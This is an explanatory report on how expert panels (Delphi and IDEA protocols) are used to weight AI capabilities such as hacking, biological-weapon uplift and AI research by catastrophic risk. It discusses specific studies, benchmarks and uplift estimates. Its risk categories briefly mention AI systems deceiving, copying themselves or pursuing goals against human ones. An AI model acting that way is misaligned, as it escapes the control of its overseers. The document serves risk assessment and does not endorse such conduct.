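# Using Expert Judgment to Weight AI Capabilities by Catastrophic Risk

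## What a risk weight is and why experts are asked to set it

A risk weight is the number that sets how much one capability counts in a combined measure of how dangerous an AI system is. These capabilities include breaking into computer networks, helping someone build a biological weapon, and carrying out AI research. Testers can score a system on each one separately, but a regulator or company that wants one figure for overall danger has to choose how much each score contributes. Car insurers can use accident records to estimate risk, but there are hardly any records of catastrophes involving AI. Researchers therefore use structured expert elicitation. They collect judgments, usually probabilities, from specialists and experienced forecasters, following fixed rules for asking questions, giving feedback and combining the answers. Engineers and earth scientists have used similar procedures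 to estimate earthquake hazards and the risks of storing nuclear waste.

Suppose one AI system scores 80 out of 100 on tests of hacking and 40 on tests of AI research, while another scores 50 and 60. Which is more dangerous? Neither system beats the other on both tests, so the answer depends on how the two scores combine. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

S = w₁·c₁ + w₂·c₂ + … + wₙ·cₙ

Here S is the overall score, each c is a measured capability on a common scale, and each w is the weight of that capability. The weights normally add up to 1. With weights of 0.5 on both hacking and AI research, the better hacker is rated more dangerous, 60 to 55. With 0.3 on hacking and 0.7 on AI research, the better researcher leads 57 to 52. The ranking reverses at a hacking weight of 0.4, and the builder of the score cannot determine from the test results whether the weight should be above or below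 that.

Real scores depend on the same choice. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that grades AI developers in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Higher scores indicate safer behaviour rather than dangerous capability as such, but the arithmetic is the same. Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 is the plain mean of its four area scores (85.7, 73.3, 75.4 and 59.8), so each area has a weight of one quarter. With these weights, xAI scores 59.6 and the Chinese developer Z.ai scores 59.3. Moving five percentage points of weight from cyber offence to manipulation would put Z.ai ahead of xAI, by 58.6 to 58.1.

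The dashboard also has a capability slider that lets the user choose w in the formula s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is a model's safety score and c is its general capability index. The result depends only on behaviour at w = 0 and only on lack of capability at w = 1. Emmerson and colleagues report that the order of models can change substantially between these values. Because c is a single general index, users cannot use the slider to give hacking skill more weight than another skill.

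Setting all the weights equal is still a value judgment. In *Ratings and rankings*, a study of composite scores such as the Human Development Index and university league tables, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) treat it as one because readers take equal weights to mean that all the parts matter equally.

A weighted sum also lets a low score in one place offset a high score in another. This is awkward when the sum measures danger, because a system that could help design a pandemic pathogen and do little else would get a modest total. The review *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) describes the additive form as fully compensatory unless its builder limits the weights or adds veto thresholds, which are levels on a single item that results on other items cannot offset. A plain sum also ignores combinations of capabilities.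 Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a capability of little concern by itself may become a concern when a system also has another.

### Three meanings of a weight

A person who says that hacking should have a weight of 0.4 could mean several things. The number might stand for total risk, the share of all expected harm that comes from cyberattacks, where expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability times its size. It might stand for marginal harm, the extra expected harm from one more point of hacking skill. Or it might record the person's sense of how important the area is. These quantities can differ a great deal, so a panel's answer about one can't be used as its answer about another.

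Marginal harm is the meaning of a weight that fits the formula. Raising c₁ by one point raises S by w₁, so if S is supposed to track expected harm, w₁ has to be the expected harm that one more point adds. Paruolo and colleagues likewise describe the ratio of two weights as the rate at which one item substitutes for the other. With a weight of 0.4 on hacking and 0.2 on AI research, two points of AI research make up for one point of hacking, even if the panel didn't intend that trade-off.

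Biological weapons show how much total risk can differ from marginal harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) splits a biological attack into stages, including planning, obtaining the agent, preparing it and releasing it. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Language models already score near the maximum on planning questions, while the hands-on stages remain hard. A gain of a few more points on a planning test would therefore add very little expected harm, even though the possible death toll is enormous, while the same gain in laboratory skill could add a lot. Anterola and colleagues also warn that design software and laboratory automation are lowering the physical barriers, so a weight that is right for one year's systems could be wrong for the next year's.

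Importance is the easiest of the three to ask about. In a common exercise, each expert divides 100 tokens among the items in an index, giving more tokens to the items that matter more. But when the tokens are used as weights in the formula, an item's influence on the final score may not match the importance experts gave it. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If staff differ far more in publications than in the other two (a variance of 7 against 1), publications account for about 78% of the variation in the final score, despite a weight of one third. Similarly, if AI systems differed widely in hacking and hardly at all in persuasion, hacking would largely determine the ranking, whatever the experts had intended.

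The same people can rank risks differently when the question changes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Rose Hadshar later summarised with the institute. It included about 80 superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. Their median forecasts for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among risks, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on such risks, and gave the most to nuclear weapons. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. The effect of an extra dollar differs from the effect of an extra point of capability, but anyone who took weights from this panel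 would still have had to choose which of its answers to use.

### Past events and benchmark scores

For hacking, data give a builder some of what is needed to set a risk weight. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. They do this with and without AI. The figure without AI assistance is the baseline, and the increase caused by access to an AI system is the uplift. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Forecasters had put a cybercrime group's unaided chance of creating working malware at 25%. A panel of cybersecurity specialists put it at 30–35% for a group with the language models of the time, an uplift of 5 to 10 percentage points.

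Such estimates can be loosely based on breach reports, catalogues of software flaws and complaints to the police. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero, so experts have no observations from which to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success. Better questions can sharpen their estimates, but there is no record of attacks to check them against.

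AI research is even harder to model, because faster AI progress could worsen almost every other risk by leaving defenders less time to prepare, but it leads to no single kind of harm that a modeller could count. Anterola and colleagues judge a model of its harm pathways "not currently feasible" and propose a threshold based on speed, which a system crosses if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Analysts can therefore try to express the danger from one of the two systems described at the start in dollars a year, but they express the danger from the other as a multiple of the usual pace of progress. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 amount to an exchange rate between those units, which only judgment can supply at present.

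Past frequencies also go out of date. In one test, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed the whole attack in none of 15 attempts. The company's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed it in six of ten. Crime figures from before 2026 describe attackers who did not have Mythos Preview.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test their systems, keep up with new models much better than crime statistics do. But they measure only what a system can do, and harm also depends on many other things. Murray and colleagues write that capabilities are "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk." Their malware panel worked in two groups, which interpreted the same results on hacking puzzles differently. One group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that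 solves hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other replied that puzzles are isolated problems, that real malware work is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Testing models on more puzzles would not have settled this, because the groups disagreed about how much solving them shows about a model's usefulness to real criminals.

Expected harm also depends on how much access attackers have to a model. Using their own provisional values, Anterola and colleagues calculate that open public access to a model as skilled as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm from cyberattacks. To keep the figure under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. The model's benchmark scores would be the same at either level of access. The dollar figures deserve little trust, since they scale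 with the uncertain $500 billion estimate and leave out any help that AI gives to defenders, but expected harm would depend on access even if they were wrong.

### What experts supply

An expert's probability in this setting is a degree of belief, a number for how strongly the expert expects something to happen given what they know. It can apply to an event that has never occurred, which makes it useful here but hard to check. Murray and colleagues use expert estimates for AI risk because little data links actual harm to the use of AI systems, and they cite the nuclear power industry as a precedent.

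The main check on degrees of belief is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Calibration is only part of accuracy. A forecaster who gives every day the same long-run chance of rain can be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Checking calibration also takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and for catastrophes given a 1% chance this century, nobody will have enough of those in time.

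Panels therefore often include people who have shown forecasting skill on other questions. Superforecasters first drew attention in a large tournament on geopolitical questions, described in *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the simple average of the crowd partly by moving its best performers into elite groups. That record covers mostly short-range questions about politics and economics. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions, unlike most real problems, are tightly defined so that organisers can score them. A specialist in virology or network security knows the subject better than a superforecaster but may have little practice in putting numbers on beliefs, so it is far from obvious whose estimate of uplift deserves more trust.

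Most existing studies estimate inputs to risk weights, such as the probability of catastrophe or the amount of uplift, but do not convert them into weights.

### Where catastrophe begins

Those ingredients do not all define catastrophe the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, counts more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as catastrophic. The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

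Even within one study, the threshold may represent different levels of severity for different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors might not be equivalent. For example, a permanent authoritarian takeover shares a category with 1 million deaths but might belong nearer to 100 million.

Changing the threshold for a catastrophe can change which risk ranks first. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. They put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons.

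## Delphi panels that rate AI risks side by side

Comparing hacking with biological weapons or AI research requires expert ratings made on the same scale and under the same rules. The Delphi method is a common way to collect them. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The organisers repeat this for several rounds and report a statistic, such as the median, as the group's answer. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues used this method to have 272 experts rate 24 AI risks. Most of those risks aren't capabilities, and the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, so the results aren't a ready-made list of weights.

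### The method's origin at RAND

RAND, a California research organisation that worked closely with the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published the first journal article about it, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. In their experiment, seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-size bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. Nobody could check whether the true number lay inside the narrower range, and panels on AI catastrophe have the same problem.

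The Delphi method's inventors wanted to pool experts' knowledge without the problems of committee discussion. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, explains that groups tend to adopt the opinion of whoever talks most, although psychologists had found no significant correlation between how much people influenced a group and how well they knew the subject. Delphi reduces this influence by keeping answers anonymous. Committees also spend time on irrelevant or repetitive remarks, which Delphi organisers can leave out of the summaries they send round. Committees press their members to compromise, whereas a Delphi organiser takes the median of the last round and accepts any remaining disagreement.

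Suppose seven experts put the chance of some event at 2, 5, 8, 10, 15, 30 and 60%. The organisers send back the median, 10%, and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers and here runs from 5 to 30%. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite the experts outside that range to defend or reconsider their answers. The expert at 60% may know of a test result that the others have missed, in which case the others should raise their estimates. Or that expert may have misread the question and can now correct the answer without embarrassment. The organisers pass on the arguments, collect counterarguments and ask for estimates again.

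RAND's own tests partly supported this reasoning. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments in which university students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions of the kind found in an almanac. Anonymous feedback usually made the group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate.

But much of the gain may come from considering the questions a second time. In an earlier experiment that Dalkey described in 1967, 23 people answered 20 almanac questions, received feedback and answered again. A control group of 11 also answered twice, without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. On all but two questions, the control group's answers converged about as much as the first group's, and its second answers were just as accurate.

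Feedback can also spread mistakes. Dalkey points out that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, and he had no way to tell whether the procedure reduces the effect of that misinformation.

The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. If the truth lies within the range of answers, the median is generally closer to it than most of them are. But if every expert errs in the same direction, the median is only guaranteed to be at least as close to the truth as the half of the answers with the larger errors. Further rounds among the same people may never expose the shared error.

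The questions in these experiments had answers that someone could look up. In his 1969 report, Dalkey sorted claims into knowledge, opinion and speculation by the strength of the evidence for them. He intended Delphi mainly for opinion, and found it hard to say how useful "refined speculation" would be to a decision-maker. An estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people within five years is probably closer to speculation than to the students' guesses about almanac facts.

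*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), published by RAND, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman wanted researchers to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps as an informal way of generating ideas. The method spread anyway, and *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a gold-standard approach in several disciplines, above all medicine. This wide acceptance doesn't show how accurate Delphi is on events without precedent.

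### How the 272 experts gave their ratings

Saeri and colleagues looked for people with at least two years' experience in a relevant role or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. They invited people from a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to suggest colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers, and approached professional networks. They invited 826 people through the first two routes, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel, apparently about 109 people, came through the volunteer form and the networks, and nobody knows how many others saw those calls but didn't respond.

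Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and 4% worked at companies building the most advanced AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public page, also lists staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from financial firms. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers report that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

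The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. In later rounds the experts saw histograms of the group's ratings, other people's anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments written by a language model. The questionnaire was pre-filled with each person's previous answers, which saved effort but also made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. Because the whole panel received feedback, there was no control group like RAND's to show how much of any change came from the feedback rather than from a second look at the question.

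Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so different, partly overlapping groups rated different risks. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If the people who know about weapons are gloomier in general than the people who know about privacy, weapons will get a higher rating even if both groups would agree about the two risks after studying them equally.

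For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The researchers described every level in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. A substantial harm could mean between 1 and 99 deaths, and a severe one up to a million. An expert who saw a 20% chance of catastrophe might put 5 points on negligible, 10 on minor, 30 on substantial, 35 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, the mean severity is 3.55.

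### The five highest ratings

The main results assume business as usual, in which governments and organisations keep their present practices but add no new measures against AI risks. (The experts also rated a second scenario with cost-effective measures.) These five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
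|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates wealth and control in the hands of a few.

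The confidence intervals overlap so much that the order of the top few risks means little. They come from a bootstrap, a calculation that resamples the raters at random many times and records how much the mean changes. They show how much the result depends on which experts happened to take part. They don't show how much the experts disagreed, and they can't correct for an error that the whole panel shares.

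A builder's choice of column matters more than the order of the risks within it. Dangerous capabilities rate only about 1% higher than false information on mean severity, but about two thirds higher on the chance of catastrophe. The gap is so small on mean severity because averaging the levels treats every step between them as equal. Moving from substantial to severe can mean going from 99 deaths to hundreds of thousands, but it adds one point, the same as moving from negligible to minor.

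Two very different forecasts can also share a mean. An expert who splits the points evenly between substantial and severe gets a mean of 3.5 and gives catastrophe no chance. Another who puts 25 points on each level from minor to catastrophic gets the same mean but gives catastrophe a 25% chance. In the panel's actual results, AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones weren't in the top five by mean severity, although the panel gave them roughly a 17% chance of causing catastrophe, well above the figure for false information.

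The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion, because they never asked the panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe and the outcomes are probably correlated. They also describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

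The panel gave 18 risks a 10% or greater chance of reaching the catastrophic level by September 2030. This means it expected at least 1.8 of these categories to reach that level, whether or not the risks are correlated. A single disaster could count in several categories, and the forecast applies only if the world carries on without new protections. Comparing the forecast with events would still be a rare check on a panel of this kind.

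### What the categories combine

The 24 risks come from an earlier MIT catalogue that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The catalogue wasn't designed for scoring AI systems, and its categories are a poor match for the skills that testers measure.

"Dangerous capabilities" shows the difficulty best. Its definition covers deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber offence, AI development, awareness of the system's own situation, and the ability to spread copies of itself. The 120 raters gave one set of probabilities for all of these together, so the study has no separate rating for AI development. A builder can't derive one from the 21.5%, because nobody recorded how much of that figure the experts would have assigned to each capability.

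The panel didn't rate hacking or biological weapons separately either. Its "Weapons and cyberattacks" category combines malicious software, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first two systems in this report differed in hacking and AI research, so the panel's figures can't be used to tell which system is more dangerous.

The two categories also overlap. The researchers reserve "weapons and cyberattacks" for harm that people cause by deliberately using AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from the same skills through misuse, accident, or a system acting against human goals. They accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Anyone who uses the two figures as separate weights would count that harm twice.

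The experts' written comments suggest that they didn't always keep the categories apart. One expert explained a severity rating for dangerous capabilities by pointing to the use of AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which fits the definition of weapons at least as well. Another expert's comment on weapons and cyberattacks was almost entirely about hacking. So two experts could give a category the same rating while thinking of different disasters.

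Other categories, such as competitive dynamics and power centralisation, describe circumstances in which AI causes harm rather than what a system can do, so no test of a model produces a score for them. One panellist described competitive dynamics as "upstream" of many other risks. For example, a race could lead a company to release a system with dangerous capabilities, which criminals then use for a cyberattack. That sequence involves three of the five highest-rated categories, but the victims are the same people in each.

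Saeri and colleagues defend the broad categories on practical grounds. Their experts already had to judge severity in two scenarios, the vulnerability of 14 industries and the responsibilities of several groups, and finer categories would have multiplied the work. This is reasonable for a study meant to set priorities across the whole field. Someone who needs weights for hacking, biological skill and AI research would do better to ask about those three directly and drop most of the rest.

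Even with better categories, the answers would describe total risk rather than marginal harm. The experts estimated how bad things might get by 2030, but they weren't asked how much the danger would rise if a model scored ten points higher on a hacking test.

### Objections to the panel and its scale

People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that having participants rate only their own specialities could inflate the estimates further. They respond that they recruited from varied backgrounds and that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose, since an estimate of 21% would meet it even if the right answer were 3%.

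If all the estimates were three times too high, the probabilities would be wrong but the weights would not be affected, because the ratio between dangerous capabilities and false information would stay the same. But each risk had its own set of specialists, so there is little reason to expect them all to have overestimated by the same factor. People drawn to work on weapons may have overestimated their risk more than people who work on misleading information did, and that difference would distort the weights.

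The panellists also had no proven record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalists would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, and they accept that specialists may be less well calibrated. Superforecasters have tended to give extreme outcomes much lower probabilities than specialists do. Readers can't judge from the study whether the specialists' knowledge made up for any loss of calibration, because none of its questions tested them against known answers.

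The severity scale has a gap between its severe and catastrophic levels. In a trial with six people who talked through their answers, the researchers found that their original financial threshold for catastrophe, $10 billion, was too low because some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. They raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. They considered adding a sixth level but decided that the added precision wouldn't justify the extra effort for the experts.

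The higher threshold didn't remove the confusion either. One expert apparently divided $100 billion by the five years of the forecast, took $20 billion a year as the threshold for a catastrophe, and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed it. Someone who pictured a single enormous disaster would have been answering a different question, and could have given a far lower estimate without disagreeing about any fact.

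It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts meant to attribute to AI. One of them asked whether the ratings should measure "absolute harm" or the difference from a world without AI. The answer matters a great deal for risk weights, because cybercrime would be expensive even without language models. An expert who counted its whole cost would have combined the harm that would happen anyway with the harm that AI adds.

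The researchers also concede that a sudden attack may be easier to picture at the catastrophic level than a slow social change, which could make security risks rank higher for reasons unrelated to their size. They call some imprecision unavoidable when one scale covers 24 risks, and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the scale first. That would help with the wording, but it couldn't settle how many deaths are as bad as the collapse of democracy, because that is a question about values.

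The experts disagreed most sharply about how many points to give to catastrophe, the severity level that matters most for risk weights. Their mean severity scores clustered around the substantial level. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI systems with conflicting goals than about risks with past cases, such as cybercrime. They think Delphi exposes such disagreements rather than resolving them. They set formal tests of consensus for the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, but not for severity, because they wanted to preserve the experts' uncertainty there.

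The same mean can therefore come from very different panels. The mean chance of dangerous capabilities causing catastrophe would be 21.5% if every expert said 21.5%, but also if half said 3% and the other half said 40%. In the second case, a builder who used the mean would be using a number that no expert gave. The researchers have made their data public, so builders can look at the spread before they choose a single figure.

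## Asking experts how much harm each level of capability adds

The 272 experts rated total risk, but risk weights depend on marginal harm, which researchers can ask about directly. They describe what an AI system can do and ask experts to estimate how likely or how large the harm would be if attackers had that system. Then they describe a more capable system and ask again. This method is called conditional elicitation because each estimate assumes a stated condition.

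Suppose an expert gives a criminal group a 25% chance of breaking into a company without AI, a 30% chance with a model that scores 40 on a hacking test, and a 50% chance with one that scores 60. The chance rises by 20 percentage points between those two scores, or one for each point on the test. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success does $1 million in damage, one more point on the test adds ten successes, or $10 million in damage a year. Anyone with a similar figure for biological skill could compare the two and set weights.

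The question is about a level of ability rather than a product, so experts can answer it before any such model exists. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues aim for about five levels per estimate and fill in the values between them, so that a developer can look up the risk when a new model is released. They also considered controlled experiments that compare people working with and without AI. These give better evidence, but they are expensive, and their results apply only to the models tested and soon go out of date.

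Experts assume that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one a model can solve. Murray and colleagues take this to mean that the model solves it more than nine times in ten, solves the easier tasks too, and usually fails at harder ones. They also encourage experts to infer what else such a model could do. This makes the estimates more realistic, but it can lead to double counting when they are used as weights. A model that solves very hard hacking puzzles is probably also good at planning and AI research. If experts allow for those skills in their estimates, and the score also gives AI research its own weight, the total counts some of the harm twice. Organisers could tell experts to hold every other skill fixed, but experts may find it hard to imagine a model that improves only at hacking.

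### The IDEA protocol

Both hacking studies described below follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate), a modified version of the Delphi method. Experts first study the material and write down their own estimates. They then see one another's answers and discuss them, usually with a moderator. Afterwards, each expert gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine the final estimates with a formula.

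The main change from a conventional Delphi is that the experts talk to each other. Face-to-face discussion usually made the estimates of RAND's students worse, but the IDEA protocol doesn't ask the group to agree. The experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning. Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of discussion made answers more accurate.

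The protocol also has a standard four-part question. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. One expert might answer 20%, 60% and 35%, with 80% confidence. Another might give the same best guess and confidence but limits of 30% and 40%. An average of best guesses would treat them alike, although the first expert is much less sure.

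People who give ranges tend to make them too narrow. Under the IDEA protocol, experts choose their own lower and upper limits and then state, as a percentage, how confident they are that the true value lies between them, instead of trying to produce a range for a fixed confidence level such as 90%. The protocol's developers found that this reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it.

The limits also have to express the expert's uncertainty about the quantity being estimated. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment, can cost anything from very little to many millions of dollars. An expert estimating the average cost should give limits for that average, which are much closer together than the costs of the cheapest and most expensive attacks. An expert who gives the range for individual attacks instead will appear far less certain about the average than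 they are.

### Five puzzles and two discussion groups

The pilot study of malware creation put conditional questions to a small panel. Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour, so seven people answered every question.

The experts considered one step of an attack on a large company, the creation of working malware by a criminal group. The organisers gave them the forecasters' baseline of a 25% chance of success without AI, then showed them five of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench, which records the fastest human team's time on each. Those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the five exercises. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest one its language model could solve.

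The experts had about 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read and give a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. They worked in two separate groups, and the organisers split up colleagues from the same organisation. These were the final estimates:

| Fastest human time on the puzzle | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
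| 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Everyone thought that a model limited to the easiest puzzle would barely help. For the hardest puzzle, Group A's estimates were 45 to 50 points above the baseline, and Group B's were 13 points above it. A weight based on Group A's average uplift would be about 3.6 times as large as one based on Group B's. Nobody gave a figure between 38% and 70%, so a builder's answer would depend heavily on how they pooled the five estimates.

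Group A expected a strong model to help unskilled criminals greatly, while Group B doubted that puzzles predict success in real operations. The experts' notes suggest that the groups didn't disagree much about how hard the puzzles were. One member of Group B said they couldn't solve the four-hour puzzle in four hours, but still put the criminals' chance at only 35%, and later 33%, because building tools around a language model is difficult. A member of Group A called the hardest puzzle complex and realistic enough to resemble software that a large company might run. Neither group had data on how far success at a puzzle carries over to criminal work.

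The discussions may have widened the split. On the four-hour puzzle, Group A's first estimates were 55%, 40% and 60%, and Group B's were 35% and 32%. After talking, the members of each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. By the hardest puzzle, when each group had already discussed four others, even the first estimates fell into two clusters (65%, 70% and 75% against 37% and 38%). One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about a puzzle's difficulty and more about whether it represented a real network. The five final numbers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. If the groups had met, one might have persuaded the other, or they might have settled in the middle.

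Discussion did seem to help in one case. A member of Group B first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle, three times the baseline, then lowered this to 30% after seeing the others' answers. The expert didn't explain the change, but it seems more likely that they corrected a misunderstanding than that they changed their mind about seven-minute puzzles.

Other misunderstandings came to light after the workshop, when the organisers confirmed in conversations that two experts had misread the question. They excluded those answers, which is reasonable. But organisers are more likely to query an odd estimate than an ordinary one, so an answer based on a misreading may stay in the results if the number looks typical. The published table doesn't mark the excluded answers, so readers can't work out how much excluding them changed the averages.

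Even people who understood the question assumed different details. Participants asked how well defended the company was, how much time the criminals had, and how skilled they were at using language models. They also asked whether the model could solve the puzzle reliably or had done so once. Murray and colleagues later settled that last point with their nine-in-ten rule. The other details matter just as much. For example, a group with a year has a better chance than one with a week, with or without AI.

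### Uneven steps between puzzles

The differences between the rows of the table matter more for setting a weight than the final figures do, and they are very uneven. Group A's average rose by 19 points between the two-hour puzzle and the four-hour one, and by 13 points between the four-hour puzzle and the hardest. Group B's average rose by 3 and 5 points over the same steps. A weighted sum needs a single number for the harm that each extra point of hacking skill adds, and neither group's answers provide one.

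Two members of Group A gave lower estimates for the two-hour puzzle than for the 42-minute one (40% instead of 45%, and 32% instead of 35%). This is inconsistent if a model that can solve the longer puzzle can also solve the shorter one, because the more capable model can't leave criminals worse off. One of the two explained that the longer puzzle seemed tedious rather than creative, and doubted that a model able to solve it could do other, more useful tasks. This expert no longer believed that solving time was a good measure of skill and answered accordingly, so any mistake was in the ranking of the puzzles.

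The order of the questions could have biased the estimates the other way. Everyone saw the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and some participants said afterwards that they felt pulled to raise their estimate each time. That would make the uplift from more capable models look larger than the experts believed it was. Organisers could test for this by showing the puzzles to some experts in random order.

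All these figures also assume that the criminals have full access to the model. If only one group in ten had full access, the average chance of success across all groups would rise from 25% to about 30%, even with Group A's estimates for the hardest puzzle. A builder who used the 72% average directly would assume that every criminal group had full access.

### From one step to a year of attacks

Malware creation is one step in an attack, and its probability alone gives no figure for harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to whole attacks. They built models of nine kinds of attack and had human experts estimate one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model calculates yearly harm as a product:

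expected yearly harm = number of criminal groups × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In the baseline without AI, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, which gives 128 successful attacks and roughly $102 million in damage a year. The formula separates the number of groups from the number of attempts per group because AI could affect them differently, by drawing in new criminals or by letting existing ones work faster.

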